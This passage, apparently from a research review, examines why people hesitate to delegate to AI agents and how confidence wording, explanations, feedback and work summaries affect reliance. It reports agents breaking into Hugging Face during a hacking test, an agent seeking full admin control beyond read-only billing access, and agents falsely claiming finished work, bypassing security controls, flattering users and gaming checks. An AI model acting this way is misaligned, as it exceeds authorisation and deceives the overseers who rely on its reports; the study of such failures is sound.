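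Records from other organisations don't suggest a general reluctance to accept AI-written code either. Across the 224 organisations in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people reviewed pull requests with traces of AI less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few very prolific contributors may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most open-source pull requests made by people working with AI closed without an explicit review.

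But people still scrutinize agents' work. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from each of the five agents studied were accepted faster on average than those from humans, but requests from four of the five drew more comments. Acceptance may have been faster only because people gave the agents smaller and better-defined jobs.

### Doubts about competence and doubts about conduct

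Some close supervision is warranted because agents still need help with long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's own researchers use coding agents. Over six months, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI concludes that agents still need considerable human steering on complex work. The agent might have succeeded without some of the interventions, and the figure doesn't show how many failures came from intervening too little or too much. But it is sensible for a user to plan to check on a day-long task, since even successful tasks of this length often involved help.

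The researchers intervened often but also delegated a great deal. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agents' time for each workday of human labour. A researcher cannot watch every step of three agents at once, and so has to choose when to check their work.

These interventions mostly concern whether the agent can do the work. A separate concern is whether it stays within what people have authorised, and in 2026 some agents did not. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 agents had taken part. OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models in response. Anthropic reports a less serious case, in which an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing records tried to obtain full administrative control and auto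 mode blocked it.

A good record at a task is weak evidence about such conduct. The agent in the billing case may have been able to set up the access. Serious breaches are also rare enough that a user is unlikely to have seen one. After a thousand tasks in a row without a breach, she could be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%, which could still be too high if a single breach might expose her customers' data.

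The break-in does not show that agents write bad code, nor does good code justify giving an agent administrative control. When the worry is an agent's conduct, limiting what it can access has an advantage over approving each step, because the limits still work after the user stops reading the approval requests.

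## What people say when they hold back

Logs and court records show how often people overrule or interrupt an agent, but seldom why. Researchers can ask for reasons in surveys and interviews. Some people doubt that the agent knows enough, while others expect it to do well but still want to do the job themselves.

### How much people want to hand over

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. The survey covered everyday tasks such as booking travel, keeping a journal or managing a budget, and each person rated nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. For each task, they imagined that an AI system could do all of it and said how much of it they would want the system to do.

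In 34% of answers, people wanted AI to do little or nothing, and in 41% they wanted it to do a lot or everything. They wanted no AI involvement in 32% of the mental health tasks but only 10% of the travel tasks. Most participants knew AI well, so the general public may be more reluctant.

These answers don't measure under-delegation, because the question didn't specify how well the system would do the task. Someone who wants no help with her journal may expect the system to write it badly, or may see no point in a journal she hasn't written herself.

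Of the attitudes Wheeler and colleagues measured, trust in the agent was most strongly linked to wanting it to do more. After adjustment for other factors, people who trusted the agent completely scored about 1.9 points higher on a five-point scale of desired automation than people who didn't trust it at all. People who were extremely worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling scored about 0.3 points lower than people with no such worry. These are correlations between answers that people gave minutes apart, and someone who likes the idea of handing over a task may therefore report more trust in the agent.

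Concern about privacy made no difference after the same adjustment, but this doesn't show that privacy is unimportant. Suppose someone distrusts a budgeting agent because it would see her bank statements. Her worry lowers her trust score, so adjusting for trust also removes most of the effect of her concern about privacy.

*Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, but 66% used AI regularly, so many people must be using systems they don't fully trust. The survey covered AI in general, which could mean anything from a chatbot to software that screens job applicants, so it can't show whether people's doubts about any particular agent are fair.

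KPMG also sells advice on adopting AI, although a university team led the research. Surveys by companies that sell agents deserve even more caution, because the vendor chooses the questions and the respondents, and benefits if readers conclude that customers are holding back needlessly.

### Doubts about what the agent knows

Before 20 students used a general-purpose agent, *Assistant or Actor?* asked what worried them. Thirteen mentioned inaccurate or invented information, 14 mentioned privacy, and 15 mentioned security or unintended actions. All 20 were studying computer science and had used chatbots, so they probably knew that language models can make things up.

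An agent's report of its own work can also be false. *Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 115 software practitioners, and 63% doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. Yet 73% said they fully understood the agents' behaviour, so at least 36% said both. The two answers are compatible, because someone who understands an agent well may have learned that its reports are unreliable.

Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people from 11 teams at a large technology company for *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, a study of an agent that joined teams' group chats and shared documents. The agent caused trouble by treating every file in a shared folder as current and quoting old or speculative notes as if they were settled policy. In one team, it left comments throughout the documents about supposed contradictions, many of which were only differences between versions. Developers arrived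 the next morning to many notifications and lost time dealing with them.

The agent also lacked local knowledge that a colleague would pick up. It tagged a vice president in 16 bug reports that engineers were supposed to handle. When someone asked how a poster was going, it shared a link to the unfinished draft, which the poster's author had not wanted anyone to see yet. It had permission to open the file but did not distinguish that from permission to share it.

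Some people who saw such mistakes began to watch everything the agent did, and others began to ignore the agent. Several compared it to a new employee, who starts with easy tasks and gets more freedom after doing them well. This is a sensible way to learn about an unfamiliar agent, but it works less well when the agent's abilities are very uneven, because people tend to assume that someone who is good at a hard task will manage an easy one. One participant noted that an agent could be excellent at debugging and still get all the social norms wrong.

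The agent found a design document that had been lost in a group chat for a month, and the technical lead then approved the document. The agent also found a fault in a way that one participant thought no human would have tried. A team that had stopped reading the agent's messages because of its bad comments would have missed both. Qadri and colleagues did not measure how often the agent was right, so they can't show which teams trusted it too little. They also work for the company that built the agent, although its developers had no access to the raw interviews.

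### Failures that gave users cause to watch

Many users watch agents closely because agents have let them down. *Babysitting AI Agents* used a language model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities for cases where an agent had not behaved as its user expected. It excluded complaints that an agent was simply unable to do a task. It found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts.

The most common complaint, in 15.4% of the failures, was that the agent kept running without making progress. In another 13.0% the agent ignored an explicit instruction, in 11.5% it departed from the agreed or expected course, and in 10.3% it reported work it had not done. One user found that the agent had never properly updated a file, although it said it had.

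The researchers then surveyed 73 experienced users, most of them software engineers or researchers. Each read descriptions of five kinds of failure and said whether they had experienced them. The answers differed greatly from the pattern on Reddit:

| Failure | Share of failures on Reddit | Users who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Giving in to the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
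| Excessive flattery or apology | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
| Claiming too much certainty | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
| Running on without progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Getting round a security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |
| Passing a check but missing its purpose | 1.9% | 4 of 17 |
| Exposing private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |

People probably post about failures that waste their time or money, but put up with flattery. Neither column shows how likely an agent is to fail on a given task. Someone who has seen an agent get stuck in a loop once in a thousand uses belongs in the second column as much as someone who sees it every day.

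These failures justify some supervision, but seldom approval of every step. A time limit is enough to stop an agent that keeps running without making progress. If an agent reports work it hasn't done, the user has to check the work itself. One participant routinely examined the code changes instead of relying on the agent's summary. Another would not let the agent write any code until they had agreed on the scope of the task.

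Supervising an agent can also take more time than it saves. One Reddit user complained that an agent strayed so often that watching it took several times longer than doing the job alone. If that estimate is right, the user's doubt is warranted, but taking the task back would be a better response than constant supervision.

The failures users should watch for may also be changing. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of reported failures in which an agent strayed from its instructions or plan fell from 31% to 21%, while the share involving wasted time or resources, or stopping too early, grew. The researchers suggest that agents became better at following instructions and users gave them longer tasks. A user who formed their habits in early 2025 may still be checking that the agent follows instructions when a spending limit would now be more useful.

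Users expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. This gives them a reason to keep checking even when nothing seems wrong, but reading the agent's messages may not help, because an agent that bypasses a security control may not report it. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI agents, though such a company has little to gain from a catalogue of agents' failures.

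### Suspicion of bias

The best-known evidence on perceived bias concerns politics. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had more than 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people thought nearly all the models leaned left. Both Democrats and Republicans saw this slant.

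When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people saw less slant, and Republicans reported slightly more interest in using the models. This suggests that perceived slant can put some people off, though the result only covers what people said they would do.

Perceived slant is also different from a tendency to err in one direction. A reader may find an accurate answer slanted because she dislikes what it implies, or miss a real bias because she shares it. Even a real slant on gun control is little reason to doubt an agent that books flights, though it would be a better reason to doubt one that summarises the news.

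Users may also suspect that an agent serves the company that made it. Wheeler and colleagues asked people how far they thought the agent would put the provider's business goals before their needs. They could have compared the answers with how much people wanted to delegate, but they published no such comparison.

None of these surveys links suspected bias to measured under-delegation, though it is plausible that distrust of biased AI makes people keep work they should hand over. To test this, researchers would need to record how biased people think an agent is, which tasks they keep from it, and how well both the person and the agent do those tasks. Without the performance data, they could find that suspicious people delegate less, but not whether those people get worse results because of it.

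### Work that people want to keep

Some reasons for holding back would remain even if the agent made no mistakes. One person Qadri and colleagues interviewed said employees should keep making decisions because that is what their employers pay them for. Another, a manager, wanted people to keep some responsibilities so they could improve at them and advance in their careers.

Someone who keeps a task to learn from it may be right to accept a slower or worse result today. A junior engineer might spend three hours on a fault that an agent could fix in ten minutes, but if she can then recognise the same fault in an agent's work, she may save much more time later. She will look distrustful in a survey that counts only the tasks she kept from the agent.

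Accountability may also explain why some people check the same agent more closely at work than on personal projects. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 31% of the practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they were more careful at work. Work projects may be harder, but mistakes there also affect customers and colleagues, and the user has to answer for them.

Fear of replacement is harder to detect. One participant in the study of workplace teammates liked that agents could free people to work on strategy, but worried that people would become dispensable as agents took over the critical parts of the work. One comment is weak evidence that such fear makes people refuse to delegate, though those who fear most for their jobs may be unwilling to say so to researchers from their own company.

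People also resisted the agent when they felt they had no say in its introduction. One participant said it had been "thrust upon" the team and objected to how much it spoke. Another complained that it sent them private messages, which they didn't remember anyone agreeing to. The agent could privately message only people listed as having agreed, but this safeguard does little for someone who doesn't know about it. Teams that had chosen to experiment with the agent were more patient with its mistakes.

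Other participants felt that the agent was watching them, and some moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to chats it couldn't see. This was a reasonable way to protect private information, but it also gave the agent less information about the team, which could lead to more of the uninformed remarks that had made people doubt it.

### Actions that others will see

People are especially reluctant to let an agent do something they can't undo. After each of five tasks, the students in *Assistant or Actor?* rated how well the agent had done, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

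| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend an internship | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students wanted to approve the email far more than the assignment, although the researchers considered the assignment the most serious task. Students could check the file the agent chose before submitting anything, but the email had already reached the professor. The researchers suggest that the students' reaction came from an action being irreversible and visible to others, and conclude that stakes alone don't explain it.

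The email also received the lowest rating for success, so some of the lost trust may reflect doubts about how well the agent wrote it. The tasks differed in too many ways to separate these causes. At least one student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, and it did, but he still thought it should have shown him the draft first. He wanted a last chance to change his mind, which a more accurate agent would not have given him.

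Software practitioners in the permissions survey made similar distinctions. When it came to reading files, 98% were more willing to give an agent permission than they were for other kinds of access. 69% were less willing to let it delete files, and 23% said they would never allow it. More than half would never give an agent full administrative control of a computer, and 62% would never give it access to sensitive data.

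This kind of caution comes from weighing the time a check takes against the harm a mistake could do. If an agent is as likely to make a mistake editing a file as sending a message to every customer, and the user can restore the file in a minute, reviewing each edit will rarely be worth the time, but reviewing the message may be worth half an hour. A user who checks only the message trusts the agent equally in both cases. But a blanket refusal can go too far. Some practitioners ruled out letting agents use Git, a system that stores earlier versions of files, at all, although many Git mistakes are easy to undo.

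### Why the stated reason may not be the real one

People's memories are a poor guide to what has happened to them. At the start of their session, the 73 users in *Babysitting AI Agents* described a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations, but only 36 described a specific failure of the kind the researchers were studying. Nobody mentioned flattery, although 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said they had experienced it. How often people named a failure unprompted did not correlate with how many recognised it from a description. An interviewer who asks why someone distrusts agents will hear about whatever comes to mind first, which may be a recent annoyance or a story in the news.

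People may also misjudge how they would react to a failure. The pilot who thought pilots would switch off the F-16's collision-avoidance system after one mistake was guessing. Among the 73 users, those who had experienced a failure rated their willingness to delegate again about 0.9 points higher on a five-point scale than those who thought a failure plausible but had only imagined it.

Experience may have taught these users that they could cope with the failure. But a study of frequent users would have missed people who gave up on agents after a failure, so its results may make failures look less discouraging than they are. The pilot's prediction could still be right for a system whose mistakes do more harm than wasting an hour.

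People's accounts of their own supervision are also unreliable. In the practitioners' survey, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read the requests carefully, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. When Anthropic tested professional testers directly, the testers approved most of the dangerous commands. These were different groups, but the gap is a reason not to rely on surveys to measure how much people check. People may report more checking than they do, so surveys could overstate micromanagement.

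How much people say they trust AI can also differ from how much they rely on it. In a survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, fewer than half of all respondents were willing to trust AI systems, yet about two-thirds of employees who used AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* said that he trusted his tool, but that this didn't mean it did what it claimed. It is hard to tell from that answer whether he would check its work.

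People may sincerely believe their reason for refusing to delegate and still be wrong about it. Suppose a manager keeps writing her own reports and says that the agent makes too many mistakes. She may have seen mistakes, but she may also enjoy the writing, or fear that her employer will need her less if the agent does it. Asking her again won't show which reason is the real one, but changing only the agent's accuracy might. If mistakes are the real reason, she should delegate more when the agent becomes more accurate. Otherwise, she will probably find another objection.

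## Experiments that change what the agent says and shows

Experiments can test why people hesitate to rely on an agent by changing one feature of the agent, or of how its work is presented, and measuring whether people then rely on it more.

A good remedy for unwarranted doubt should make people accept more of an agent's right answers without accepting more of its wrong ones. Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 answers right, and a user accepts 60 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. A new display leads her to accept 72 right answers and 13 wrong ones. Both acceptance rates have risen by 15 percentage points, so she is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. She still benefits, because the agent is usually right and she has accepted 12 more right answers but only three more wrong ones. If the agent had got only 20 answers right, the same increases in acceptance rates would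 have added three right answers and 12 wrong ones.

### Letting people adjust the output

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether people would use an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts. Participants used nine facts about each high school student to predict the student's percentile on a maths test. The researchers told them that a statistical model using the same facts was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

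In the first study, 32% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. The share rose to 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule half of the forecasts completely. A second study, with 816 people, tried tighter limits:

| Largest change allowed | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
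| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

Adjusting a forecast by 2 percentiles does little to correct a model that is off by 17.5, so people are unlikely to have chosen the model because they expected to correct its errors. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people wanted some control but did not need much.

A third study measured accuracy after people had tried a method and seen their errors. In the second round, people who adjusted the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, compared with 18.2 for those who used the forecasts unchanged, 20.3 for those who adjusted them without limit, and 24.5 for those who relied on themselves. People chose their own method in this round, but the researchers had randomly assigned which kind of adjustment was on offer, and people offered the limited kind did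 better overall. If the same errors applied to the second study, raising the share of people who used the model from 47% to 70% would cut the average miss from about 21.5 percentiles to 19.9.

Limiting adjustments did no harm here because participants knew nothing that the model didn't. A limit would have stopped the sales planner who raised a forecast by 600 units because she knew about a promotion. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that tight limits may not help when people have important information of their own. It would also be hard to set a limit for an agent's plan, because changing one word can spoil the result.

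The option to adjust a model's forecasts may also not reduce people's doubts about the model. In the first two studies, it made no notable difference to how accurate people thought the model was. In the third, people who had been able to adjust the forecasts later thought better of the model relative to themselves. When given the choice, 30% of them used it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had earlier been forced to do so. But the people who were forced had made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they hadn't seen how inaccurate theirs would have been.

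The option to adjust forecasts also made people more willing to use forecasts from another person. In a further experiment, being able to adjust by 5 percentiles raised the share who chose the model from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%. This looks more like a general reluctance to give up control than a belief that the model is bad.

### When an agent misstates its confidence

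An agent that reports how likely it is to be right can help a user decide which answers to check, but only if the figure is accurate. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the effect of inaccurate figures. They asked 126 people which of three American cities appeared in a photograph. Participants answered, saw an AI system's answer and its confidence, and could then change their answer. The system was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

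A second experiment, with another 126 people, added information during ten practice tasks. Participants learned whether the system's confidence was too low, accurate or too high, and saw the results of each task and the system's overall accuracy. The table shows how many percentage points people's accuracy rose once they had seen the system's answers:

| Average stated confidence | Gain without extra information | Gain with extra information |
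|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| 70% (accurate) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| 80% (too high) | 7.2 | 8.0 |

People working alone got about 65% of these photographs right. A 12-point improvement would take them to about 77%, which is better than the system's 70%. Understating the system's confidence eliminated almost half of that improvement, because people rejected more of its correct advice. Overstating it eliminated nearly as much, because they accepted more wrong advice.

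Without the extra information, fewer than three in ten people noticed that the confidence figures were wrong, so their doubt about the system that understated its ability was reasonable. Someone who expects to be right 65% of the time has little reason to switch to an answer shown with 60% confidence. The error was in the figure, which the designers would have to fix.

The extra information helped about three-quarters of people recognise that the figures were wrong, but it also created unwarranted doubt. People whose system understated its ability now had evidence that it was better than its figures suggested, yet they rated their trust in its predictions at only 4.4 out of 7. People whose system gave accurate figures rated their trust at 5.0, although both systems had been right in seven of the ten practice tasks. People whose system overstated its ability also rated their trust at 4.4.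 They accepted less wrong advice than their counterparts in the first experiment but rejected more correct advice, so their accuracy hardly improved. The researchers gave all the information together, so the results don't show whether the description of the system or the feedback lowered people's trust.

### Hedged and confident wording

Language models usually express confidence in words, and people respond strongly to the wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% of those that began "I'm sure it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. A 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, cited in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), also found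 that first-person expressions of uncertainty can reduce reliance on a language model's answers.

If the wording matched the model's real chance of being right, people could use it to decide which answers to doubt. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people, who read a model's answers and explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Given one right answer and one wrong one, people rated the right one higher only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. The models' usual explanations therefore left out much of the information in those probabilities about which answers were likely to be right.

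Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence. They simulated matched wording by selecting the cases where the expressed confidence fitted the model's internal probability. In these cases, people gave better-calibrated estimates and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

But matched wording did not make people's own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most of them lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A hedge would be more useful to someone who could look up the answer or ask an expert.

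### Disclaimers and requests for confirmation

These experiments measured people's immediate reactions to an agent's answers. None followed users for weeks or months, so the claim that blanket disclaimers teach people to doubt correct work over time is an inference.

The inference is plausible, because a warning on every answer doesn't show which answers are wrong. Suppose an agent gets 90 of 100 answers right. If it puts a warning on all 100, a user who takes the warnings seriously will doubt 90 right answers. If she learns to ignore them, she will also ignore the warnings on the ten wrong answers. If the agent instead puts warnings on only 20 answers, including eight of the ten wrong ones, an answer with a warning is wrong 40% of the time and one without is wrong 2.5% of the time. She then knows which answers to check first.

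Needless requests for confirmation might also make users doubt the agent, since someone who has to confirm every step of a routine task could reasonably conclude that the agent often gets such steps wrong. This is again an inference, and the measurements so far give it little support. When Anthropic tested permission requests, people rejected fewer dangerous commands after many requests than after a few, which looks more like inattention than growing suspicion.

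Zheng and colleagues found that an assistant's questions can also make people less critical. They gave 180 people everyday decisions with fixed requirements, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. The assistant first asked half the participants two questions about their preferences. Each person then received one recommendation that met all the requirements and two that each broke one.

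| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The assistant's questions raised acceptance of correct and faulty recommendations by similar amounts. People who answered them accepted 60% of faulty recommendations when the fault was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. They also felt the assistant understood them better, which may have made checking seem less necessary. Their general trust in it did not change.

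Some of the extra acceptance probably came from better recommendations, because the assistant followed the preferences people gave but chose between the options at random for people it hadn't asked. Asking which kind of lock someone prefers is also very different from repeatedly asking whether to continue. The experiment therefore shows that useful questions can reduce doubt, but it doesn't rule out that needless questions create it.

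Replacing hedges with confident wording would not solve the problem. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that people rely heavily on confident phrases, and Li and colleagues measured the harm of overstated confidence. Their second experiment suggests that people who discover the exaggeration then trust the agent's predictions too little. Confident words may not have the same effects as the overstated percentages Li and colleagues tested. But if they do, an agent that always sounds certain will first encourage over-reliance and later cause the doubt its designers wanted to prevent.

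### Explanations

Someone who doubts what an agent knows might want to see its reasons. In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, which Zheng and colleagues summarise, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether correct or incorrect, and did not help human-AI teams perform better.

One likely reason is that a system can explain a wrong answer as easily as a right one. Readers who can't find the flaw may trust the answer because it comes with an explanation. Steyvers and colleagues found evidence of this when they varied the length of explanations. People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when the model gave only an answer and a confidence level. But they rated a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, so the extra text made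 them more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Explanations can still reduce under-reliance if the agent is usually right, as in the example with 80 right answers. They become dangerous when the agent is often wrong or its errors are serious.

Sources may be more useful, because a reader can compare them with the agent's answer. Zheng and colleagues cite a later study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance but sources helped people reject incorrect answers. But a source helps only if someone opens it, and in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people opened at least one source for fewer than half of the recommendations, although they could find the planted faults without opening any.

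### Feedback and track records

People can learn when to believe an agent's explanations if they later find out whether it was right. Berger and colleagues looked for this effect in their re-analysis of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected. They compared each human-AI team with the human or the AI alone, whichever did better. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, with 95% credible intervals. Negative numbers mean the team did worse.

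| | No feedback on results | Feedback on results |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Experiments with AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Across all experiments, the evidence that feedback helps is weak. It is stronger in experiments where the AI system explained its answers, while feedback had no clear benefit in those without explanations. This fits the idea that explanations mislead people who never see the outcome but become useful when people can check them against results.

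However, the comparison can't establish cause. None of the experiments randomly assigned whether people received feedback, so the two sets may differ in other ways. Only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both feedback and explanations. A better team score also doesn't show whether people rejected fewer right answers or accepted fewer wrong ones. The most direct evidence about under-reliance comes from three experiments for which Berger and colleagues had data on each trial. In these, when people received useful information about performance, they learned over time to follow an AI system that was better than they were.

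Other experiments suggest that feedback can backfire. In the admissions studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen a superior model's results were less willing to bet on it. After receiving feedback on ten tasks, some of Li and colleagues' participants came to trust the system too little.

A short record may contain too little information to show that an agent is better than its user. Suppose the user is right 65% of the time, the agent 70%, and their errors are independent. Both would need to do about 700 tasks before the expected gap between their scores was twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance. If the agent were right 90% of the time, about 20 tasks would be enough. The typical experiment in Berger and colleagues' data had 30 tasks, so many participants could not have learned that a slightly better agent was better, even with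 feedback.

A record of thousands of earlier cases would solve this problem if those cases resemble the user's own. But people also have to use the record well. The radiologists who gave an AI system's predictions about a quarter of the proper weight had already seen figures on its accuracy.

### Showing an agent's work

An agent that browses the web or edits files can show users what it did at each step. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes three studies of how to present this record, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and lists its actions with screenshots.

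In the first study, people ran the agent themselves and found the list long and repetitive. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. The result was wrong in 10 of 12 completed attempts. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the users noticed.

In the second study, people judged finished answers with the help of three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a written account with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

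| Summary | Correct judgements of right answers | Correct judgements of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 92% | 39% |
| Written account | 83% | 52% |
| Checklist | 100% | 65% |

The checklist did best on both measures but took the longest, at almost nine minutes per task. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and the flowchart drew the most attention to that process. The comparison is exploratory because each summary came with different tasks and only one right answer.

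For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full list of actions and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Twelve new people judged some answers with this display and some with a version of the original. The published averages imply the counts in the first two rows:

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
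| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, and the whole increase came from two right answers that people no longer rejected. Two cases are far too few to show that the display reduces unwarranted doubt. People missed as many errors as before and were more confident when they missed one.

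The checklist's design may explain some of this confidence. The researchers wrote it by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still received a green tick. An independent check of each requirement might work better, but the study did not test one.

The new display seems to have made each check slightly faster without raising the share of errors caught. The time saved could still be valuable to someone who has to review an agent's work.

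### Which remedies reduce aversion most

In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) combined 89 results from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. On average, the remedies reduced it by 0.23 standard deviations. If willingness to use an algorithm is normally distributed, a random person who received a remedy would be more willing than a random person who didn't about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the remedies had no effect.

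The researchers divided the remedies into those aimed at the person, the algorithm and the context in which people use it. Changes to the context worked best, with an average effect of 0.55, or about 65% on the same measure. The approaches they consider most promising include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms.

These figures measure how much aversion fell, not how much people's decisions improved. Telling people that an algorithm is popular could make them use a bad one as readily as a good one, and it does not help them recognise when a good one is wrong. To test whether such a remedy reduces unwarranted doubt without causing over-reliance, an experiment would have to include both right and wrong advice and count how much of each people accept.
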